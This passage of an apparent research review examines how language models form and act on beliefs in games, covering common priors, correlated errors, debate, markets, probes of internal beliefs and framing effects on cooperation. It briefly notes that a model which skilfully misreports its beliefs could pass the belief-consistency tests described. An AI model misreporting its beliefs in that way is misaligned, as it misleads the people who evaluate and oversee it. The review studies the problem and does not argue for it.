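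The models' priors differed considerably. GPT-4.1's was closest to the distribution for people, who return 0.37 on average according to an earlier meta-analysis. The priors of GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns. Those of Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B had two peaks, as though each combined two expectations about B.

The averages are more reliable than the spreads. The chains recover the whole prior if the model draws each answer at random from its posterior, but the prompt called for a single prediction. If a Bayesian's prior matched the human distribution and she always answered with her posterior average, her chains would have the correct average but a standard deviation of about 0.08 instead of 0.11. The method also assumes Bayesian updating, so some of the differences between models could come from how they update.

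Yan and colleagues checked the estimates against actual play only for GPT-4.1. The model saw one past transaction and then decided, as player B, how much to return. The table compares its choices with Bayesian predictions from three priors.

| Prior | Typical error | Correlation with choices |
|---|---|---|
| All fractions equally likely | 0.161 | 0.79 |
| Human distribution | 0.127 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1's estimated prior | 0.119 | 0.82 |

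The model's own prior fits best, but only slightly better than the human one. The test also compares a belief about what others return with a decision about how much to return. A player B who cares only about money returns nothing, whatever she expects others to do. The fit therefore suggests that GPT-4.1 did roughly what it thought was normal, not that it chose a best response to its belief.

Copies of a model with identical weights can hold different beliefs when their prompts differ. When Yan and colleagues replaced the neutral player A with figures such as Mahatma Gandhi or Mark Zuckerberg, GPT-4.1's average expectation ranged from 0.30 to 0.45. This variation is compatible with a common prior between copies, because a Bayesian can reasonably use player A's identity to predict how B will act. To refute a common prior, the experimenter would have to change something irrelevant, such as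 the order of the sentences, and find that the copies' beliefs still differed.

### What shared errors show

Models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree when both are wrong, especially if both are accurate or have features in common.

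In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

*TRACE* (2026) gives a formula for how much a panel of *n* models is worth if their errors have an average correlation of ρ:

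effective number of independent models = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent ones.

Forecasting errors can be correlated without any shared beliefs, though. Suppose two forecasters independently give probabilities scattered around 0.5 (with a standard deviation of 0.1) for fair coin tosses. Their errors (forecast minus outcome) have a correlation of 0.96, because both miss by about 0.5 in the same direction every time. Identical wrong answers to multiple-choice questions are better evidence that models have learned similar things.

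Shared errors make it plausible that models' priors overlap, but they do not show that the models have a common prior. If one model's probabilities were always 0.2 higher than another's, for example, their forecasts would be perfectly correlated, but the two models would still have reason to bet against each other.

### Does debate spread evidence or conformity?

*TRACE* cautions that applying Aumann's theorem to debates in which models reach agreement is "a modeling assumption, not a theorem". If two copies of a model with the same prompt disagree, neither has private evidence, and the difference comes from random sampling. Agreement may then average out some of this noise, or one copy may simply adopt the other's answer.

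*Silent Dissent* (2026) examined agents that gave in to a unanimous majority. In three of four models, a tool for reading internal activity still detected the premise behind the agent's original answer, which suggests that the agent conformed without changing its mind. But the tool also detected the premise behind the majority's answer, and strengthening the original premise restored the original answer only in the Qwen models. The original premise could also remain after a real change of mind, since a player may remember reasons she no longer accepts.

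The martingale property is another test. The debating copies in He and colleagues' experiments violated it when judging papers, but not detectably when forecasting events.

Agents with different evidence may still fail to combine it if their messages reveal too little. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a task in which Alice and Bob hold different pieces of a chain of evidence. In one case, Alice's first piece makes an action 70% likely to be correct. Bob's piece lowers this to 55%, and Alice's second piece, which she can interpret only once she knows Bob's, lowers it to 45%. If they exchange probabilities, they reject the action. If they only name the action they prefer, Alice recommends it, Bob agrees, and she never learns that his evidence pointed the other way. With evidence of these strengths, naming only actions leads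 to the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

Shi and colleagues had pretrained language models solve mazes in pairs, with each agent seeing only part of the maze. When the models stated probabilities in words, they often did no better than when they just named an action. Performance improved consistently once the researchers corrected the probabilities to match how often the actions were right, so that an action rated at 70%, for example, was right about 70% of the time. Models that fail to agree on the right answer may therefore have compatible priors but report their beliefs inaccurately.

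### Markets and trade

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether models can learn from one another's trades. Three agents received private signals that together revealed the answer to a yes-or-no question, then traded a security that paid 1 if the answer was yes and 0 otherwise. In theory, rational traders should push the price to the correct value in all four versions of the task.

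In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The median market probability of the correct answer was almost 1 in the two easiest versions, but fell to 0.73 in the third and 0.5 in the hardest, which resembles the muddy children puzzle. Letting the agents post messages did not help. In April, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in the three easier versions. In the hardest, they were less often confidently wrong, but their prices tended to stay near 0.5.

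This is the closest to a group test of the agreement theorem, but it reveals little about priors. The signals together determine the answer, so different priors would no longer matter once the agents had pooled their signals. The decline with difficulty points more to trouble reasoning about what others know than to different priors. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found that models generally priced an asset close to its fundamental value, but the agents knew this value, so they had little to disagree about.

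Trade between models would not by itself show that they have different priors. In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) assume a common prior and derive what they call trade from limits on computation. Each player commits to a sequence of moves that repeats endlessly, and a player with more computing power can use a longer sequence.

In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player repeats a fixed sequence of moves. If both sequences have the same length, whoever is losing can switch to one that beats the other's move every time, so the players never settle. If the lengths are 100 and 101, each position in one sequence meets each position in the other equally often, so neither player can exploit the other's pattern.

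Li and Deng prove that players with growing and nearly equal power can reach a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game if their power always differs slightly, but may fail to in some games if it is identical. They count this failure as trade, although no one exchanges anything. They did not test language models. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) shows that trade can also arise when traders depart from Bayes' rule, because they can come to disagree about public information and bet against each other.

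### What a direct test would look like

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether two language models share a prior and know that they do. A test could start with the four-state exchange, disguised as a search for a faulty machine, with the prior and both players' information stated in the prompt. The experimenter would run it once with state 1 as the true state and once with state 3. In both runs, Rowena should first announce 1/2 and Colin 1/3. In state 1, Rowena should then repeat 1/2. In state 3, Colin's announcement rules out state 4 for her, so she should drop to 0 and he should follow. Agents that agree out of conformity would settle between 1/3 and 1/2 in both runs.

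In the next part, the prompt would not state the prior. It might describe a stranger who asks for a loan and a neighbour who vouches for him. Each model would estimate, in a separate conversation, how often such strangers repay and how often neighbours vouch for strangers who repay and for strangers who don't. The experimenter would compare repeated answers from one model, answers to reworded prompts with the same content, and answers from different models. The repeated answers would show how much of the variation is noise. The models would also guess each other's estimates, which would test whether they can predict how similar their priors are.

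Finally, the models would see each other's estimates, revise their own and receive an offer to bet. If one still gives repayment a probability of two-thirds and the other one-third, each expects to gain 33 cents from an even bet of a dollar. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* shows how to use such gains to measure the distance between priors. The larger the expected gains that can be common knowledge between the two sides, relative to the largest possible payoff, the further apart their priors must be. The bet about rain would be a control, because a model that accepts it despite a stated common prior may also accept other bets for some reason other than different priors.

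Even a clear disagreement between models would not strictly prove that they have different priors. In *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, Lipman (2003) considered players who have different priors but agree about which states are possible. He showed that players with a common prior and different private information could match these players' beliefs exactly, up to any finite number of layers of beliefs about beliefs. An experimenter can control the information in the prompt, but not what each model learned in training.

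## Comparing what models say, what they represent and what they do

Comparing two models' stated probabilities shows whether they share a prior only if the models act on those probabilities. Suppose a player chooses X or Y. X pays 3 if the opponent plays X, Y pays 2 if the opponent plays Y, and the player otherwise gets nothing. A player who thinks the opponent will play X with probability *p* expects 3*p* from X and 2(1 − *p*) from Y, so X is the best response whenever *p* is above 0.4. A model that states a probability above 0.4 but chooses Y is therefore not best responding to the belief it stated.

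Suppose a language model states a probability of 0.7 and then plays Y, even though that probability implies that Y earns 0.6 on average and X earns 2.1. If the payoffs describe its goals, the model has either misreported its belief or failed to act on it. Researchers cannot tell which from one round, but they can compare many statements with many choices or look for the belief in the network's internal activity.

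### Tests that use only words and choices

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests that require only the model's statements, its choices and the truth.

Suppose that in 200 rounds of the game above, the model states a 0.7 probability that the opponent will play X. The model plays X in 160 of these rounds and Y in 40, and the opponent plays X in 140, as predicted. If the opponent played X 70% of the time in both groups of rounds, the model's 40 choices of Y look like noise. But if the opponent played X in 75% of the rounds in which the model chose X, and in only 50% of those in which it chose Y, an observer who knows the stated belief could predict the opponent better by also looking at the model's choice. In that case, the model's choice was influenced by information about the opponent that was missing from its stated belief.

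The independence test checks that, among cases with the same stated belief, the model's choice carries no further information about the truth. The monotonicity test checks that choices shift steadily in one direction as the stated belief rises. A model that chose X more often at a stated belief of 0.7 than at 0.3, but less often at 0.9 than at 0.7, would fail it. With three or more actions, the researchers check whether any set of payoffs would make the observed shifts reasonable.

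Neither test requires the experimenter to know the model's goals. The switching point of 0.4 applies only to a player who cares about the points. A player who dislikes X might switch at 0.8, and one whose choices are noisy might never switch completely. But if a player's payoff depends only on her action and the truth, the details of a case can affect her choice only through her belief. Given that belief, her choice provides no further information about the truth, whatever her goals are.

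An honest player can still fail, as when a doctor treats older patients more cautiously on principle but also underestimates how much age raises the risk of a disease. Her caution would then predict the disease better than her stated probabilities do. Yamin and colleagues deliberately count such a tendency as part of the belief. Rounding can also cause a failure, because if a model rounds both 0.66 and 0.74 to 0.7, its choices may still reflect the difference.

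Passing both tests shows only that a nearly rational player who held the stated beliefs could have produced the same data. A model that skilfully misreports its beliefs could also pass.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. Two used patient data on heart disease and diabetes. The other two, about feverish and crying children, used probability models that a paediatrics expert built. The model estimated the probability of a condition in one conversation and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer in another.

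All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence test. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers predicted the true condition first from the stated belief alone, then from the belief and the choice together. The table shows how much adding the choice reduced the squared prediction error.

| | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
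| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22% | −3% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 11% | 5% | 30% |

The average was about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This is true of most tasks, but on the heart disease task, every model's choices contained substantial information missing from its stated probabilities.

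The models did better on monotonicity. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were inconclusive, and only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly failed. Stated beliefs can guide choices in this way without being coherent. The probabilities the models gave before and after a further observation about a patient often violated the martingale property, even for models that did well on the other tests.

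### Reading beliefs from internal activity

The independence test can reveal that a model has unstated information, but not where that information is or how accurate it is. With open models, researchers can search the network for the information. As a model processes a prompt, each layer of the network produces thousands of numbers. A probe is a simple statistical model that uses these numbers to predict some quantity, such as the opponent's probability of playing A. Researchers train the probe on games whose answers they know, then apply it to new ones. Its estimate is called a decoded belief.

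Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared decoded beliefs, stated beliefs and actions in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game:

- In repeated matrix games, both players choose A or B each round. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer.
- In a simplified poker game, three players each hold one of 20 cards and bet for up to three rounds.
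- In The Chameleon, four players take turns to say a word related to a secret word. One of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the secret word and tries to blend in.

The researchers decoded five hidden facts: the opponent's strategy and the Nash equilibrium in matrix games, an opponent's card in poker, and the secret word and the chameleon's identity in the third game. Decoded beliefs were more accurate than stated ones for every fact except the secret word, for which the researchers could not train an ordinary probe.

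They also checked whether the probe was solving the games by itself, by training an equally simple predictor on the payoffs and past moves from the prompt. The predictor did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, a task close to counting his past moves, but no better than chance at finding the equilibrium. So the language model must have done some of the computation, at least for the equilibrium.

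However, the comparison with stated beliefs favours the probe, because it learned from thousands of games how opponents' strategies were distributed, while the model had to answer without such examples. Suppose the opponent has played A in both rounds. In these games, the opponent's probability of playing A was equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, so the best estimate after two As is 0.75. But the model was not told this and was asked for the opponent's "most likely" strategy. The strategy that best explains two As is to play A every time. A model that gave this sensible answer would still have scored worse than the probe.

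Sobotka and colleagues measured updating with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation between actual and Bayesian changes in belief. Early in a game, it was higher for decoded beliefs than for stated ones. It then fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games. Llama's decoded beliefs about which of two types of opponent it faced moved about as far as they should at first, but too little later.

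One possible reason is that the model tracks the share of the opponent's moves that were A. Suppose one type of opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and the other with probability 0.63. Under Bayes' rule, each A multiplies the odds of the second type by 2.25 in every round. But a single move can change the share of As by at most a half in round 2 and a fifteenth in round 15, so a player who followed this share would react less and less to new moves.

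A probe may also find information that the model does not use. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues tried to change the decoded belief by adding the probe's weights to the network's activity. They then checked whether the model's choices moved closer to those it makes when the new belief is true. This happened in about 70% of trials in matrix games (chance is 50%), but only at around the chance rate for gpt-oss 20B in poker. The activity that the probe reads therefore somewhat influences the model's choices, but the network may also store the same belief elsewhere.

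### What the models could have earned

Sobotka and colleagues also measured the gap between belief and action without altering the network. In 1,000 matrix games per model, they calculated how much the model would have earned by best-responding to its decoded belief. In about 95% of games, that amount was more than the model's actual play earned on average.

They report that Llama 3.1 70B's own play achieved 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice. Best-responding to its decoded belief would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement still possible over its own play. The two percentages have different baselines, so it helps to put them on one scale.

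| Way of choosing | Average payoff (random = 0, best possible = 100) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B's own play | 34.4 |
| Best response to its decoded belief | 97.5 |
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 100 |

With two actions, a score of 34.4 means that Llama gave the better action an average probability of about 67%, with more weight on games where the choice mattered more. That is well short of the best response, which gives it 100%. The 95% figure is less informative because it shows only how often there was room for improvement, not how much. A model that gave the better action a probability of 99% would fall slightly short of the best response in every game.

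Beliefs about the opponent don't explain the whole gap. The payoffs were random, so in about half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the example that Sobotka and colleagues print, B yields 9.6 or 7.9 and A yields 4.2 or 4.4, so a player who chooses A has failed to compare the payoffs, whatever she expects the opponent to do.

Llama also preferred the letter A, even when the researchers listed B first. When A was the best response, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was the best response, the probability of B was much lower and varied widely. A player with such a bias who always chooses A when it is better, but chooses at random with equal odds when B is better, would score only about 50 on the scale above.

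Adding the decoded belief to the prompt reduced this bias, but it did not reliably raise the models' payoffs. They apparently had trouble turning even an explicit belief into a choice. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 had a milder form of this problem when it answered without reasoning.

A model can play well without holding every belief a researcher might look for. In one version of the matrix games, the opponent was one of two types with different payoffs. Researchers had great difficulty using probes to decode which type Llama faced, yet it chose the best response 94% of the time. It may have responded to the opponent's past moves without working out the opponent's type.

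### Models that reason before they act

The models in these experiments were open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025, and they had to answer with a single letter or a short phrase, without written reasoning. Sobotka and colleagues therefore repeated some tests with GPT-5.4 mini, which also answered without reasoning first, and with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering. The researchers could study only the stated beliefs of these additional models, because the companies do not provide access to internal activity.

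The two reasoning models stated more accurate beliefs in almost all tests and mostly lost the letter bias. Their Bayesian coherence still declined over the rounds, but more slowly. GPT-5.4 mini would have earned more by best-responding to its stated belief in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games. There is no such comparison for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so these experiments do not show whether models that reason still earn less than they would by best-responding to their stated beliefs.

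In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how reasoning before a move affected gpt-oss-20b. The model had to navigate a small maze with no opponent, pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers decoded its internal beliefs about its position, the key and the door, and measured how much value each move lost compared with the best move given those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first, even though the beliefs decoded after reasoning were less precise.

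These numbers are rough because the researchers had to infer what the model valued from its own moves. Their estimates correctly predicted 45% of new moves when the model reasoned first and 29% when it didn't, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect than editing the internal activity. When Okcu and colleagues added one sentence recommending the model's second choice, its preferred move changed in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. Adding a pattern of activity associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random pattern.

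Models can reason correctly in writing and still make a choice that doesn't match their reasoning, as some did in Ring 11–20. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a similar "knowing-doing gap" in Gemma 2 27B, which had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. In 89% of its answers, the model correctly worked out which option a standard exploration rule favoured, but it did not reliably choose that option.

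### Training a model to use its beliefs

Qiu and colleagues' flight recommenders include two versions of Gemma 2 9B that differ only in their training. One learned from the Bayesian Assistant and the other from the oracle. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of both. In the fifth round, the Bayesian-trained model recommended the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the oracle-trained model.

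The researchers decoded each model's belief about what the user wanted and its policy, meaning the probability that it would recommend each flight. When the decoded policy was closer to the Bayesian one, the model's behaviour was too. There was no such relationship between the decoded belief and the model's behaviour.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the probe read the policy just before the model wrote the number of its chosen flight, so it measured something very close to the choice itself. A belief is further removed from the choice. A model can badly misjudge how much the user cares about price and still recommend the right flight if that flight is both the cheapest and the shortest, while a tiny error can change the recommendation when two flights are almost equally good. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that their result does not show that beliefs are irrelevant.

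They then tried to change the models' beliefs by mixing in the average internal activity from cases in which the user felt strongly about one feature, such as price. They checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and not otherwise. A model that ignored the new belief would score 0.5. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77 and the oracle-trained model 0.52.

The change had an effect only when it covered several layers and many positions in the text. Sobotka and colleagues edited only one layer, which may partly explain why their edit had so little effect. The comparison between the two flight models is not entirely fair, because Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the layers and positions that worked best for the Bayesian-trained model.

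Finally, they put each model's decoded belief into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained model, and from 69% to 78% for the oracle-trained one. The Bayesian-trained model was therefore already using nearly everything the probe could find, and its remaining errors came mostly from the beliefs themselves. Llama 3.1 70B, which had no such training, fell far short of this in the matrix games, but the Bayesian-trained model shows that a large gap between belief and action is avoidable, at least on a narrow task that a model has trained on.

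### Predicting one's own behaviour

A player can also have beliefs about its own future choices. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) studied such beliefs in the trust game, where the amount sent triples. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B predicted how traits such as age or openness would affect the amount sent. The models then played the sender as 50 fictional characters.

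When the researchers asked for predictions in dollars, the median correlation between the predicted and actual order of the groups was 0.83 for Gemma, 0.50 for Llama 70B and 0 for Llama 8B. Explaining the game before asking about a character's trust in others did not consistently improve the predictions.

Another test included the models' own predictions in the prompt before they played. The correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for Llama 8B, but fell from 0.40 to 0 for Gemma. When the prompt contained altered predictions instead, the models mostly did not follow them, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.40. The models also predicted the choices of individual characters over several rounds, and in most cases their errors were larger for later rounds.

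The correlations are noisy. A trait with two values, such as US citizenship, can only produce a correlation of 1 or −1. If a trait hardly affects the amount sent, the order of the groups is mostly due to chance.

Mannekote and colleagues also did not ask how much the sender expected the other player to return, which is the belief that matters most to a sender. In a single round, sending money is worthwhile only if the sender expects to get back more than a third of the tripled amount. The study shows that these models were often poor at predicting their own role-play, but it does not show whether they chose best responses.

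### What counts as a belief

Economists usually infer people's beliefs from their choices, or pay them for accurate predictions. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that neither method works well for language models, which cannot receive payment and may not have stable preferences. They propose looking inside the network for something that plays the role of a belief, and suggest four criteria, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

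- Accuracy: it is mostly correct on questions that the model should be able to answer.
- Coherence: it is consistent across related statements and does not change when someone rephrases a question.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works for different subjects.
- Use: it guides what the model does.

High accuracy alone does not show that a probe detects truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that distinguished true statements from false ones more than 80% of the time. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that merely coincided with truth in the original statements.

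Sobotka and colleagues rely mainly on accuracy, because the hidden facts of a game have definite answers. They define an internal belief as the estimate that a simple probe can extract when the model chooses, and they say they do not assume the model uses it. This definition makes sense for measuring how much information is available, but such a probe can hide a model's mistakes.

Suppose a model playing the game of X and Y always overestimates the opponent's probability of playing X by 0.3. When the true probability is 0.2, the model believes it is 0.5 and plays X, which is the best response to that belief. A probe trained on the true probabilities learns to subtract 0.3, so it decodes a belief of 0.2, to which the best response is Y. A researcher would conclude that the model had failed to act on its belief, when it had acted on a belief that was wrong.

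Yamin and colleagues' tests could not show which belief the model acts on, because they do not establish its goals. A player who believes 0.2 but strongly likes X would also choose X. If the model's goal is to earn points, an experimenter can identify the belief by varying the payoff for Y. A player who believes 0.5 switches from X to Y once Y pays more than 3, while one who believes 0.2 switches once Y pays more than 0.75.

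## What altered games and wording reveal about the causes of deviations

Varying a payoff can reveal which belief a model acts on, but only if the model plays to maximize its points and has interpreted the game correctly. When play departs from game theory's prediction, either condition may have failed. Experimenters can narrow down the cause by changing either the game's wording or its payoffs while holding the other fixed. A player who responds only to incentives should ignore new wording and react to new payoffs.

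Most deviations have five plausible explanations. The model may recall the solution to a famous game, react to the wording, pursue a goal other than the stated payoff, imitate how people play, or miscalculate.

### Recall of a famous solution

Textbooks explain the Prisoner's Dilemma so often that a model could memorise the rule "defect" and follow it without looking at the payoffs. The rule holds for every Prisoner's Dilemma, so the model could apply it even to payoffs it has never seen. *CHBench* (2025), a benchmark of strategic reasoning, dismisses this worry because each classic game is a class of games and not one specific instance, but that doesn't rule out memorising a rule for the whole class.

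Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, removed the names altogether. They drew whole-number payoffs at random from −9 to 9 for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, had to give both players' equilibrium probabilities. It succeeded at a game if, in any of four attempts, the amounts the two players could gain by deviating added up to less than a fifth of the payoff range. The table shows success rates by the number of actions each player had.

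| | Two actions | Three actions | Five actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, shown three solved examples | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Equal probability for every action | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| The action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on solved games with two or three actions | 100% | 97% | 61% |

The same model, Qwen 3.5 9B, answered textbook games perfectly, and Nie and colleagues conclude that it had recalled those answers. But the answer format also differed. The textbook games required an action, while these games required two lists of probabilities in a strict format, with no room for written reasoning. The format may explain some of the failures, since a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, gave a readable answer only 8% of the time. Still, about two-thirds of random zero-sum games with two actions have an equilibrium in which neither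 player randomises, and Qwen 3.5 9B must have missed roughly half or more of these easy cases.

The last row shows that the network could learn to do better. After training, the quality of its answers also hardly changed when Nie and colleagues reordered the rows and columns, as one would expect from a player who calculates.

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) instead kept the familiar names but changed the payoffs. They tested Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large over 16 rounds.

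| | Original Prisoner's Dilemma | Altered payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 each | 6 each |
| Both defect | 2 each | 2 each |
| Only one defects | 6 for the defector, 1 for the other | 4 for the defector, 1 for the other |

The altered game is a Stag Hunt, so defection no longer dominates. In a single round, cooperating is the best response for any player who believes the other is more than one-third likely to cooperate.

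The results of this study are more mixed than Zhang and Sarkar suggest when they cite it as evidence that models keep playing the old strategy after the equilibrium has changed. Many models moved towards cooperation, while Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often stayed cautious. Both reactions are hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B had already cooperated with copies of themselves in every round of the original game, so they could do well in the altered one without noticing the change. Caution could also be rational, because a player who expects the other to defect should still defect in the altered game.

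*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a cleaner test by swapping the outcomes of cooperating and defecting, so that cooperating gives the shorter prison sentence. A model that still defects is responding to the action's name rather than the payoffs.

Georgousis and colleagues also tripled the stakes in rock-paper-scissors when rock meets paper. Playing each move a third of the time is then a mistake, because an opponent who always plays paper wins an average of two-thirds of a point per round. At the new equilibrium, players choose scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. Many models stayed close to equal thirds, which is consistent with recalling the usual solution. However, the researchers counted a shift towards the higher-reward moves as a sign of adaptation, even though the equilibrium shifts towards scissors, the only move whose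 stakes did not change. Playing more paper would fit their measure, but it is the best response to a random opponent, not the equilibrium strategy.

Renaming the actions had less effect than changing the payoffs. It disrupted Mistral Large's play but had little effect on the stronger models. Similarly, retelling the muddy children puzzle with new stories made little difference to the models that could solve it.

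### Sensitivity to framing

An early study by Lorè and Heydari (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 four games in different social settings, such as diplomacy or a casual friendship. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2's choices depended most on the structure of the games, followed by GPT-4's, while GPT-3.5's depended mainly on the setting. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimated the size of such effects from published cooperation rates for three models in the same four types of game. A story about friends sharing raised cooperation by 31 percentage points compared with a business story.

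Newer experiments change single words in the prompt. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four older open models play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves, without writing out their reasoning. The original prompt named the game and stated its equilibrium. The researchers then removed one cue after another. The table shows how often one of the two players cooperated.

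| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the stated equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Without the game's name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With every payoff doubled and raised by 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| With "Circle" and "Square" as the actions | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

Llama 3 8B looked like the most rational of the four models only while the prompt included the name, so its defection probably came from memory. The larger models cooperated as long as the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". A player who cared about the other's payoff would have kept choosing the cooperative action under its new label, because the payoffs had the same structure. Written reasoning also changed the result, as Llama 3 70B almost always defected with the original prompt when it reasoned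 step by step.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also adjusted the strength of one pattern of internal activity in Llama 3 8B, which moved the probability of cooperation anywhere from 0 to 0.93. They report that ranking three models by the strength of a cooperative signal at the end of the network gives the same order as ranking them by their behaviour with step-by-step reasoning. This seems to be a mistake, because Llama 3 70B had the strongest signal but defected most by their own measure.

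Moral wording can also change how often models cooperate. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes two prompts with identical payoffs and the same instruction to maximise points. One offers the choice to "cooperate" or "defect", the other to cooperate "fairly" or to "exploit the other person for personal gain". In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), moral wording raised cooperation compared with game-theoretic wording and with wording about risk. Presenting a character's description as a table made the agents less cooperative. Moral wording may affect the model's goals, since it indicates which action is wrong, but the layout of a description gives no such information.

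Showing payoffs as numbers can instead move models toward equilibrium choices. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to realistic stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. Across 14 models, equilibrium choices rose by 7.7 percentage points, and choices that were best for the group fell by 10.6 points. In 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs and no story, models chose the equilibrium action 91% of the time on average.

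Some models change their behavior little when a game is reworded. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recast a public goods game as a story about a community project. Llama 3.3 70B still contributed a lot, and o1-mini contributed somewhat more than before but still mostly kept its money.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found both patterns in one game. Each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and can challenge the other's claim. When the researchers replaced the story-like rules with a formal or a bare description, GPT-4o mini's rate of bluffing on low numbers rose from 8% to 65–67%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed at 58–59%. The new prompts also dropped the word "bluff" and repeated in every round which claims were allowed, so the wording is not the only possible cause.

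Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number should not matter either, because it leaves every best response unchanged. But in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), higher stakes moved most models further from the four standard strategies of repeated play, although GPT stayed about as close to them as before. This is weaker evidence of irrationality than it seems, because a player with quantal responses, whose choices are noisy, reacts more strongly when the differences between payoffs grow.

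### Goals other than the stated payoff

A model that understands a game and ignores irrelevant wording may still choose according to a different goal from the one the prompt assumes. One sign of this would be that models agree in games that mainly require reasoning but disagree in games that pit self-interest against the common good. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) reported this pattern in 826,990 decisions by 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. The prompts labelled the actions with neutral letters such as J and F, so the words "cooperate" and "defect" could not have caused the differences.

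| Score, from 0 to 1 | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Strategic depth | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Competitiveness | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Cooperation | 0.015 (GPT-5 Nano) | 0.715 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
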